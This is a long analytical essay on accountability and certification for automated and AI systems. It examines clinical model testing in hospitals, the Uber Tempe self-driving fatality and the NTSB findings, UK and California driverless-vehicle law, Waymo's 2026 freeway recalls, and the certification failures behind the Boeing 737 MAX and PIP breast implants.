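Hospitals can share testing without giving the vendor that choice. In the four-site study, each health system analysed its own records by a common method and shared only the results, so no patient data left the hospital. Small hospitals could pool their results the same way until they had enough cases, and an independent group could set the definitions. The vendor could supply the software. Epic, for example, released free validation tools in 2024, which hospitals could use to apply the agreed definitions. Pooling would hide differences between members, so it works best for hospitals with similar patients. Each hospital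 would still have to check its own alert volume and response times.

Some hospitals build or retrain models themselves. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, rather than regulate it as a commercial device or leave it unregulated, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. These centres can test a model on their own patients, but the people who judge it may be colleagues of those who built it. A framework for academic centres would also not help a community hospital that tunes a vendor's model with the vendor's tools, even though that hospital has changed a model its patients depend on.

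The hospital has to decide whether to turn the model on, no matter who tests it, and it can only decide well if the vendor has agreed to provide what the test requires. This is best settled in the purchase contract, which can require access to past scores, notice of each new version and a period of silent operation, in which the model produces scores that staff do not see. The Boston hospitals ran the second Epic model this way and learned how many false alarms to expect before any nurse received one. A large health system can insist on such terms, but a small hospital that already keeps all its records in the vendor's software has much less bargaining power. A condition set by the FDA or an accreditor would help the small hospital more than advice to negotiate.

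## Driverless cars: the Tempe collision and the laws since

Testing a driverless car on public roads eventually means letting it drive, whereas a hospital can test a model without acting on its output. Companies usually put an employee in the driver's seat to catch the car's mistakes. That safeguard failed in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Hers was the first known pedestrian death in a collision with a self-driving car.

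The fullest account of the Tempe collision is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is an independent US agency that investigates accidents to prevent others. It does not assign legal fault, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

### What the software detected

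The car carried radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", and used the class and the object's past movement to predict its path. But whenever the class changed, the software discarded the past movement and treated the object as new. It also did not allow by default for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk, although it could predict such a crossing if it tracked the person steadily as a pedestrian.

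| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the software concluded |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | A vehicle, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | An unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, either still or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | 45 | A bicycle, first still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane, which the car could steer around |
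| 1.2 | 43 | A bicycle in the car's path, too close to steer around |
| 0.2 | 41 | Collision still imminent; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | The safety driver takes the wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough for the car to stop, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the evidence that she was walking across the road.

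Uber had good reason to expect people to cross there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its safety drivers told investigators that they met jaywalkers. Uber trained these drivers with motorised dummies that moved into the road, but it did not design its software to account for jaywalkers.

### Which brakes were switched off

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and, as designed, delayed its response for one second. Uber called this delay "action suppression" and applied it whenever avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The delay let the software check for a false alarm and gave the driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver that it had begun. If braking within the limits could still prevent the crash after the delay, the car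 braked. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

A rough calculation from the logged speeds shows how much these rules mattered. When the pause began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had immediately braked at the permitted 7 metres per second squared, its speed at impact would have been:

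v = √(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second, or 18 mph

The actual impact speed was 39 mph. Even without the pause, it would have been about 35 mph because the system limited how fast braking could build up. Uber later removed the pause, allowed hard braking to reduce the force of a crash, and quadrupled the limit on build-up.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. They switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered Volvo's systems incompatible with Uber's, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo had enabled Uber to set up the car this way.

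Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results probably overstate the system's performance somewhat, since Volvo assumed perfect sensors and specified the pedestrian function only for speeds up to 43 mph. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, ran a standard XC90 at a dummy with a bicycle on a closed course, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. By the time Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo which system would take priority. The two systems had been incompatible, but the companies could have fixed that before the crash.

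### How Uber supervised its safety drivers

These decisions left the safety driver as the main protection for other road users. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and did not look up until one second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

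Uber banned phones at the wheel and had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine, so the company knew that drivers were using their phones. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber had given her a performance award.

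Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet so that it could run more cars. The second employee had also helped to watch the road, and their presence would have made it harder for the first to watch television. Uber's test group had no safety department, and its head of operations did the work of a safety manager.

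The NTSB attributed the driver's distraction partly to *automation complacency*, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully because it seldom fails. Research in aviation, air traffic control and industry has found that people are consistently bad at such monitoring, and get worse as the automation becomes more reliable. Uber's plan for emergencies depended on this kind of monitoring, and the company had removed much of the support for it.

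### What the state required, and who was prosecuted

Arizona required little of companies testing automated cars. Under a 2015 executive order, they could test as long as someone, inside or outside the car, could direct its movement if necessary. They did not have to apply for permission or submit a safety plan. A new order, issued 17 days before the crash, required a written statement from companies testing with nobody in the car, though the state had no process for checking it. Uber did not have to file a statement because it had a driver in the car.

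The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards, had no standard for automated driving. It invited developers to submit voluntary safety self-assessments, which did not need its approval. Uber submitted its first one eight months after the crash. Therefore, no certifying organisation had examined the software, the disabled brakes or the supervision of drivers before Uber used public roads.

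The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, along with Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. It recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate self-assessments, and that Arizona have experts review each company's plan for inattentive drivers before issuing a permit.

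Only the driver faced prosecution. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability. The driver was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Ryan, Porter and colleagues, in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems*, call the settlement a missed opportunity to test in a civil trial who is liable when AI contributes to a death.

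### The York role-responsibility model

The University of York group, whose senses of responsibility the first section set out, used Tempe as a worked example for a method of mapping responsibility. Ryan and colleagues build each map from statements of one form:

Actor (A) is responsible for Occurrence (O)

An actor can be a person, an institution or an AI system. An occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission, and an asterisk marks those of an AI system. Each statement also specifies the type of responsibility, such as role or causal. One statement about Tempe would be "the safety driver is role-responsible for monitoring for potential collisions". The map links the statements to show, for instance, which actor is subordinate to another or uses something another produces.

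The analyst draws the map twice, first to show who was supposed to do what, and then to mark each failure with a word such as "late", "missing" or "insufficient", a technique borrowed from established hazard analysis. The analyst then works out whether each person who failed in a role became a cause of the harm, morally responsible for it or legally liable, whereas an AI system can only become a cause.

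The main results for Tempe, from the later of the two York papers, are as follows.

| Actor | Planned role | What went wrong | Responsibility afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test group | Analyse risks and monitor the driver's attentiveness | Insufficient risk assessment and monitoring | Moral |
| Driving software | Warn of a collision* | Late warning | Causal only |
| Safety driver | Watch for collisions and intervene | Insufficient monitoring and late intervention | Moral, plus criminal liability for endangerment |
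| Pedestrian | Follow the rules of the road and watch for collisions | Crossed outside a crosswalk | Causal |

Ryan and colleagues conclude that failures by several other parties increased the burden of risk on the driver and made her more likely to become a liability sink. She is the only party on the map with criminal liability. The NTSB's list of causes contains most of the same facts, but the map shows how one failure made the next person's task harder. Poor risk assessment led to software that could not predict Herzberg's path, so the warning came too late to help a driver whose attention nobody was checking.

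However, she does not fit the usual description of a liability sink, someone who takes the blame for outputs they did not create. She was convicted for her own conduct. She broke a rule she knew about, and an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. In the daylight example from the first section, by contrast, the car hands over control too late for anyone to act.

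The result is more mixed under Porter and colleagues' test, which requires that a duty be achievable with the support available. The driver could easily watch the road for a minute, but doing so alone for a whole shift, on a familiar route where the car rarely needed her to intervene, was much harder. Uber knew that other drivers had failed to do it. It was reasonable to hold her responsible, but not solely responsible.

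The map does not measure how much each party contributed, so it cannot settle how to divide the responsibility. Ryan and colleagues leave criteria for that to future research. Because the accident report names no individuals, the map treats Uber's test group as a single actor and cannot show who decided to remove the second employee. Ryan and colleagues call this the problem of *many hands*, where so many people contribute to an organisation's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for any of them. Their discussion of regulators concentrates on NHTSA, although the NTSB named Arizona's transport department as a contributor.

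### Responsibility claims in a safety case

The Tempe map was drawn with knowledge of the accident. In their 2025 paper, Ryan and colleagues propose drawing such maps before a system enters service and including them in its safety case. Companies often use a chart to record who is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed for each project task. Ryan and colleagues consider these charts too coarse for AI, where a hazard may begin with a data supplier and end with a doctor or driver.

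The 2025 paper also changes what moral responsibility means in the maps. An actor is responsible if it is "answerable", meaning others can fairly ask it to justify what it did. Whether it deserves blame depends on the reasons it gives. The change is meant to suit safety engineering, where people are more likely to report problems if they do not expect to be punished.

Their forward-looking example is a model that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes will develop complications within six months. Records for patients from deprived areas have more gaps, and many clinics built up the training database over many years. The analysts marked the database as a possible failure, traced which patients and clinicians it would affect, and added tasks to reduce the harm. Because the map covers development and use, it can show a clinician relying on data that somebody else failed to collect.

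A safety case of this kind could have exposed one of Uber's failures before the crash. If Uber had claimed that it was responsible for monitoring its drivers' attentiveness, an assessor would have asked for evidence. Uber could not have supplied much, because it recorded the violations it found but not how often it checked for them. However, this would have required an assessor with the power to refuse approval, which Arizona did not provide. A company could also assign every responsibility to an owner and still give its safety driver a task that no one can do for hours at a time, so the assessor has to check that the roles are realistic too.

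### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has written a similar division of roles into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene. The Act also requires safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

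Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, typically the manufacturer or the software developer. This company must have a good reputation and enough money and competence to meet its obligations. It is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the self-driving test once on the road, so its duty covers software updates and changing conditions as well as the original design.

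The Act then distinguishes between two kinds of journey. On some, a person in the vehicle can take over, and the Act calls this person the *user-in-charge*. While the car drives itself, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way it drives. If it speeds or runs a red light, the authorised company is responsible. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance and must stay fit to drive. The immunity ends if the car signals the user to take over and the time allowed runs out. The car must give the user enough time and must cope safely if the user does not respond. Uber's alarm sounded a fifth of a second before impact, which would not have counted as enough time.

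On other journeys, such as a trip in a driverless taxi, nobody in the vehicle is in charge. A *licensed operator* must then detect and respond to problems during the journey. One company may be both the authorised entity and the licensed operator.

Both kinds of company have a duty of candour about safety. It is a crime to give the regulator false information relevant to a vehicle's safety, or to withhold relevant information, and the penalties are heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured. Each company must nominate a person to answer for the information it supplies, and that person can also be prosecuted. This partly addresses the problem of many hands, because at least one person has a personal reason to find out what colleagues know.

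The Act also regulates vehicles once they are in use. The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish its findings. It can demand information, impose fines, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Separate inspectors will investigate incidents to find out what happened without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. Under a 2018 law, the insurer must compensate the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

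The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it is not yet operating because ministers must first bring it into force and make detailed regulations. The government planned to complete this in the second half of 2027, and brought forward a separate permit scheme to spring 2026 so that companies could pilot driverless passenger services. On the 2027 timetable, there are no authorised self-driving entities in late 2026 and nobody has yet relied on the user's immunity.

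Even if it were in force, the Act would not have protected the driver in Tempe. Her job was to monitor the car and intervene, so the car would not have counted as self-driving, and British law would have treated her as its driver. The Act is designed for finished products, and the Tempe car was still being tested. Treating the two differently is reasonable if it stops companies from selling unfinished systems as self-driving, but test drivers would still be blamed as they were before the Act.

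### California and Waymo

California has more experience with cars with no driver at all. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, is the main operator there. It develops its driving software and runs its own taxis. It needs a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), while NHTSA oversees safety defects nationally.

California rules approved in April 2026 require a manufacturer to test with a safety driver, and then without one, before applying to offer a service. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports a minimum of 50,000 miles at each stage for light vehicles. By the calculation in the first section, driving that far without a particular failure shows with 95% confidence only that the failure happens less than once in about 16,700 miles. The state therefore depends heavily on monitoring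 after it issues a permit.

The freeway problem of 2026 shows how that monitoring worked. According to Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones*, Waymo's Field Safety Committee met on 20 April to begin reviewing an incident from 11 April and five other events. More cars entered active construction zones on 18 May, and Waymo paused freeway rides that month.

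In June Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall covering 3,871 vehicles. The software could let a car enter a closed construction zone on a freeway "and continue driving at speed" (*Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*, 2026). The remedy was a software update, which did not require cars to return to a garage. Waymo began the update on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* notes that Waymo owns its fleet, so no private owner could delay the update. InsideEVs also expected Waymo's newer vans, which use the sixth generation of its driving system, to be unaffected.

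The remedy did not work well enough. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. In one case the DMV cited, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. A driver's video of it spread widely, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Three more closed-lane incidents followed on 9 November, so some Waymo cars were still using freeways after the incidents on 5 and 6 November.

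On 11 November the DMV changed Waymo's permit to bar its cars from the state's freeways. It told the broadcaster KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections made after May (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The public learned of the order six days later. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority.

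Waymo also filed two new recalls, each covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, including those with the sixth-generation system. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers reports that Waymo had fixed one defect with software before filing the recall and was still working on the other. The immediate remedy for closed lanes was to keep the cars off freeways.

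Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV will lift its restriction once Waymo shows that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no date. Waymo says it is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel, though KQED describes the California order as covering tests as well. Those specialists have much the same task as the safety driver in Tempe, so it matters how Waymo supervises them.

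Waymo's internal monitoring found the problem in spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* records an earlier case, in September 2025, when field monitoring caught a car passing a school bus too early. But Waymo also decided that its June update was good enough, and later incidents showed that it was not. According to Waymo, no one was hurt in the construction zones, so the state acted before an injury, whereas Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after a death.

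### What Waymo's safety figures can show

Waymo defends its record by comparing its cars with human drivers, using figures it produced itself. Its analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, which Fortune reported in November, found 82% fewer crashes that caused injury. Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Potter.

Waymo's researchers explained the basic method in a 2025 paper on an earlier 56.7 million miles. They counted crashes per million miles with no one at the wheel, regardless of fault, and compared this rate with one for human drivers in the same cities. They estimated the human rate from police records and adjusted it for injuries not reported to the police. They also gave more weight to the areas where Waymo drove most.

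This is a reasonable design, and the difference is too large for small errors in the human rate to explain. Outsiders can also partly check the crash counts, because a federal order requires companies to report crashes. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day, and the agency opened an investigation. But Waymo chooses the benchmark and the adjustments, and the human rate is an estimate. The total also combines many versions of the software, so it is weaker evidence about the newest one.

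More importantly, the comparison could not have revealed the freeway problem. Cars that drive into a construction zone without hitting anyone add nothing to the count of injury crashes, and the 2025 paper covered only surface streets. A fleet can be safer than human drivers on average and still have a defect that would eventually kill a road worker. The DMV was therefore right to act on the specific hazard despite the fleet's average, and its restriction still let Waymo drive on the city streets where most of the evidence came from.

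### Whether one responsible company is enough

The British Act and California's permits both make a company answerable for how the car drives. Victims and regulators can therefore demand an explanation without first working out which programmer or supplier caused a fault. The company also can't excuse itself by saying that a passenger should have been watching.

Making a single company responsible would not have fixed the problem at Tempe, because Uber already developed the software, ran the fleet and employed the driver. Uber had no enforceable duty to show anyone outside the company that its arrangements were safe. Britain's authorisation and candour duties would impose such a duty for finished vehicles. California's permit imposed one on Waymo, although the state barred the cars from freeways only after two rounds of incidents.

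Focusing on a single company can also hide the contributions of others. Volvo had enabled Uber to switch off the car's emergency braking, and the public knows this because the NTSB looked beyond Uber. A recall notice reveals much less. Waymo's June filings list its driving system as the defective component and name no supplier. That may be accurate, since Waymo develops the system, but a weakness in a bought-in sensor could be listed the same way. The company can use contracts to make its suppliers provide evidence and share the cost of failures, but other companies that buy the same sensor would still not learn of the weakness unless the regulator or an investigator asked about it.

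Remote staff are harder to protect from prosecution. Driverless taxis still rely on people in control rooms to guide the car or deal with a breakdown, and they may have only a camera view and a few seconds to understand the situation. The British immunity does not cover them because it applies to a user-in-charge, who must be in the vehicle. If a remote worker gives bad guidance and the car hits someone, the licensed operator will be accountable for its service, but prosecutors could still consider charging the worker.

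California's April rules include standards for remote operations staff, according to Sierra Daily News. Such standards would have to cover the employer's conduct as well as the worker's training. Uber trained its safety drivers for at least three weeks and banned phones, yet it seldom checked whether they were watching the road. A regulator could ask a taxi company how many cars each remote worker handles, how long shifts last and how often a supervisor reviews the recordings. The regulator would then know, before an accident puts a worker in court, whether a person can do the job.

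## When certifiers fail: the Boeing 737 MAX and PIP breast implants

Certifying organisations approved both the Boeing 737 MAX and the PIP breast implant through established procedures, and both approvals proved wrong. Neither was an AI product, but they show how a certifier can fail. The Tempe collision cannot show this, because no outside body had examined Uber's car beforehand. Two MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people on board, and PIP sold women around the world implants filled with unapproved silicone.

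### How the FAA delegates findings to Boeing

The FAA must find that a manufacturer's design complies with the rules, but the law lets it delegate many of these findings. Under Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), a programme the FAA set up in 2005, some of a manufacturer's employees make findings on the agency's behalf. Boeing pays its delegates, but in this role they represent the FAA.

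The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the most detailed account of how this worked for the MAX. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But two less political reviews reached similar conclusions about delegation.

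The FAA meant to delegate well-understood or low-risk work and to keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). At first the FAA kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, the flight-control software later involved in both crashes. It delegated approval of one in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the other, which needed corrections, and at the same time let Boeing approve the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

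### How MCAS changed and who knew

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated by adding software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could push the nose down without any command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail. It relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing's earlier version for a military tanker used at least two sensors and moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the stick.

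Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds and conditions that airline flights rarely meet, and it could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS repeatedly, and in the first crash the pilots countered it more than 20 times.

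The House committee's evidence shows how much of this stayed inside Boeing.

| Date | Inside Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator takes over ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and finds the result "catastrophic" | Boeing does not pass on the result |
| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a delegate agrees | Reviewers treat MCAS as a modification and give it little attention |
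| 30 March 2016 | Managers approve the more powerful MCAS; about three hours later, the chief technical pilot asks to remove MCAS from the flight manual | An official agrees, unaware of the redesign |
| June 2016 | A delegate asks what happens if the sensor is faulty, and a colleague answers, wrongly, that MCAS shuts down | The delegate does not report the concern |

Four delegates knew about the simulator result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. They didn't necessarily break a rule, because Boeing had no specific duty to share the result. According to the minutes of the 2013 meeting, a reason for playing down MCAS was that presenting it as new might have "a greater certification and training impact". In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the delegates who answered said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

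Boeing replied that it had told the FAA many times about the wider range of MCAS, and that FAA staff had observed the new version during flight tests. The committee accepts that some documents mentioned it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) helps reconcile the two accounts. The review team, drawn from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities under an independent chair, found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents when MCAS changed, and that no document submitted to the FAA assessed MCAS as a complete function. Different FAA groups therefore saw different pieces. The FAA wrote 88 "issue papers" on notable features of the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS.

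The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS even though it and Boeing had followed the established process. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments until after the first crash. An earlier report by the same office had faulted Boeing for not submitting documents on the changes to MCAS, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Even if nobody lies, a process is a weak basis for approval if both sides can follow it while the certifier misunderstands a critical function.

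### Who answered for the crashes, and what changed

In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, but a jury acquitted him in 2022. The FAA had to explain itself to Congress and investigators, but victims have little chance of recovering damages from it. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that the government is immune from claims that the FAA was negligent in certifying an aircraft, because deciding how thoroughly to check a manufacturer's work is a policy choice.

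Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a crew command, and how that system can fail. The FAA must approve each delegate, and the delegates' managers may not interfere with their work. These rules address the specific failures with MCAS. A delegate who had seen the simulator result would now have much stronger grounds to insist that Boeing disclose it.

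Taking work back from delegates was not enough to make the FAA independent. While the agency was testing the corrected MAX before its return to service, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure, according to a Senate Commerce Committee investigation.

The FAA has since restored most of the authority it took from Boeing. In 2019 it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production faults. From September 2025, Boeing and the agency issued the certificates in alternate weeks. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the two reached similar findings. In July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could again issue all of these certificates. The agency had argued in 2025 that delegating these final checks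 would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly.

The alternating weeks were a sensible test of whether Boeing's staff check finished aircraft as strictly as the government does. But as Airways points out, an airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft, not the design of the model. Checking each new MAX would not have exposed the danger of MCAS, which was part of the approved design. The FAA also renewed Boeing's wider delegation for three years in May 2025. The inspector general still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open. One is to update the rule on changes to existing models so that it deals with new technology, which would cover a case like MCAS.

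### How PIP substituted unapproved silicone

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold breast implants across Europe and beyond. Under the EU directive then in force, it needed a notified body to assess its quality system and examine the design of its implants. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, to do this.

PIP's design file specified an approved medical silicone, but the company filled many of its implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system, which, as documented, would have produced safe implants. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced each visit beforehand, so PIP had time to hide the industrial silicone. During those years, TÜV never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested.

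French authorities discovered the substitution in 2010, and PIP became insolvent. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received PIP implants in 2008, had them removed (Irish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. According to Brick Court Chambers, her lawyers argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that it was not using the approved silicone. TÜV Rheinland could have checked this without a laboratory by comparing the amount of approved gel PIP bought with the number of implants it sold. PIP could have forged the invoices, but the supplier's records would have contradicted them.

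### What the Schmitt ruling requires of a notified body

Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the directive required. In February 2017, the EU court ruled in case C-219/15 that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look at the manufacturer's business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. Bristows, a law firm, explains that the court gave notified bodies some discretion in how they did their work, subject to a general duty of due diligence.

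The court also held that the directive was meant to protect patients, but that whether they could claim damages from a notified body that broke its duties depended on national law.

The weakness of this rule is that an auditor who never checks the invoices is unlikely to find evidence that would trigger the duty to investigate. Still, the ruling is a reasonable reading of the directive, which said that a notified body *may* make unannounced visits. It would also have been harsh to penalise one company for a gap in common practice. When the European Commission recommended unannounced audits in 2013, it noted that there was no established practice for them.

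The EU has since closed much of this gap for medical devices. The Medical Devices Regulation requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and to test a sample of the devices or of the production. A manufacturer can no longer count on having time to hide its materials before every audit.

### The claims in Germany and France

In June 2017 the German Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim because TÜV Rheinland had no evidence that would have required it to do more. But in February 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court decided that German law allows claims against a notified body that breaches its duties, because those duties exist partly to protect patients. It sent the case back to a lower court to establish whether TÜV had breached them.

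In France, a commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court overturned that reversal in 2018 and sent the case to the Paris Court of Appeal. In May 2021 that court held that TÜV had been negligent and had to compensate many of the claimants, with the amounts to be set later. TÜV has maintained throughout that it did its work properly and that PIP deceived it.

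The EU ruling allowed both results, because so much depended on national law and on what the auditors should have noticed. This meant years of litigation for patients, who sued the certifier because the manufacturer had no money. A certifier's liability is most valuable to victims when the manufacturer cannot pay, but it can also make a certifier pay for a fraud that someone else planned.

### What the two failures have in common

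Both certifiers depended on the applicant for information and saw mainly what it chose to present. Boeing knew about the simulator result, and PIP knew what was in its implants. PIP's product did not match its approved design, so testing a few implants could have exposed the fraud. MCAS, however, worked as Boeing had designed it, and the design was dangerous, so testing an aircraft against its documents would have revealed little. The danger would have been much clearer from Boeing's internal test records.

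In both cases, the applicant also employed or paid the people who checked its work. There is stronger evidence that this mattered at Boeing, where delegates reported pressure and several kept quiet about facts that an independent reviewer would have wanted to know. A delegate who delays an aircraft may damage their career. TÜV's auditors had no such personal tie to PIP, though a certification company can lose a customer by being strict. But nothing here shows that TÜV approved PIP to keep its fee, and the general lack of unannounced audits suggests that other notified bodies could have been deceived in the same way.

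Paying certifiers from public funds doesn't remove this conflict either, because a regulator that wants to avoid delaying an important manufacturer can come under similar pressure. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own engineers and sided with Boeing, for example over lightning protection on the 787.

The third common weakness was an examination so narrow that the certifier could complete the required steps without establishing whether the product was safe. TÜV assessed the quality system and the design file but did not test the implants the factory produced. For the MAX, the rules on modified aircraft focused the review on the parts that had changed and the areas those changes affected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this approach worked for separate changes but not for their combined effect on the aircraft and its crew.

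### The case for delegation and private certification

Regulators delegate because they lack the staff and detailed knowledge to check everything themselves. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, most aviation authorities delegate, and extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the authority stays engaged. The House committee acknowledges that US airlines had only one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when delegation was widespread. That record also reflects good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control, so it cannot show that delegation is safe, but it does make it hard to argue that delegation usually leads to disaster.

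The MAX case provides some support for using delegates. In December 2015, nearly three years before the first crash, a Boeing delegate asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. An FAA engineer with less knowledge of the design might not have thought to ask. But the concern never led to an adequate design change. This is more a reason to protect delegates and give them a direct route to the regulator, as the 2020 law tries to do, than to abolish delegation.

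A regulator that delegates still needs enough experts to decide what it should not delegate. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing was short of specialists, and some of its engineers had limited experience of key technical aspects of the MAX. A regulator in that position delegates because it lacks expertise, which it also needs to supervise the delegates. Private certification has the same limit. A notified body can employ specialists whom a small country's government could not afford, but the authority that designates the body must be able to recognise poor work.

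### What this implies for certifying AI

Neither case is direct evidence about AI, so any implications for AI are inferred. A certifier that reads a developer's documents but never sees the data or the running system would be in much the same position as TÜV at PIP. If the documents described scans from forty hospitals when most of the training images came from two, the certifier could not tell, just as a design file could not show which silicone was in an implant.

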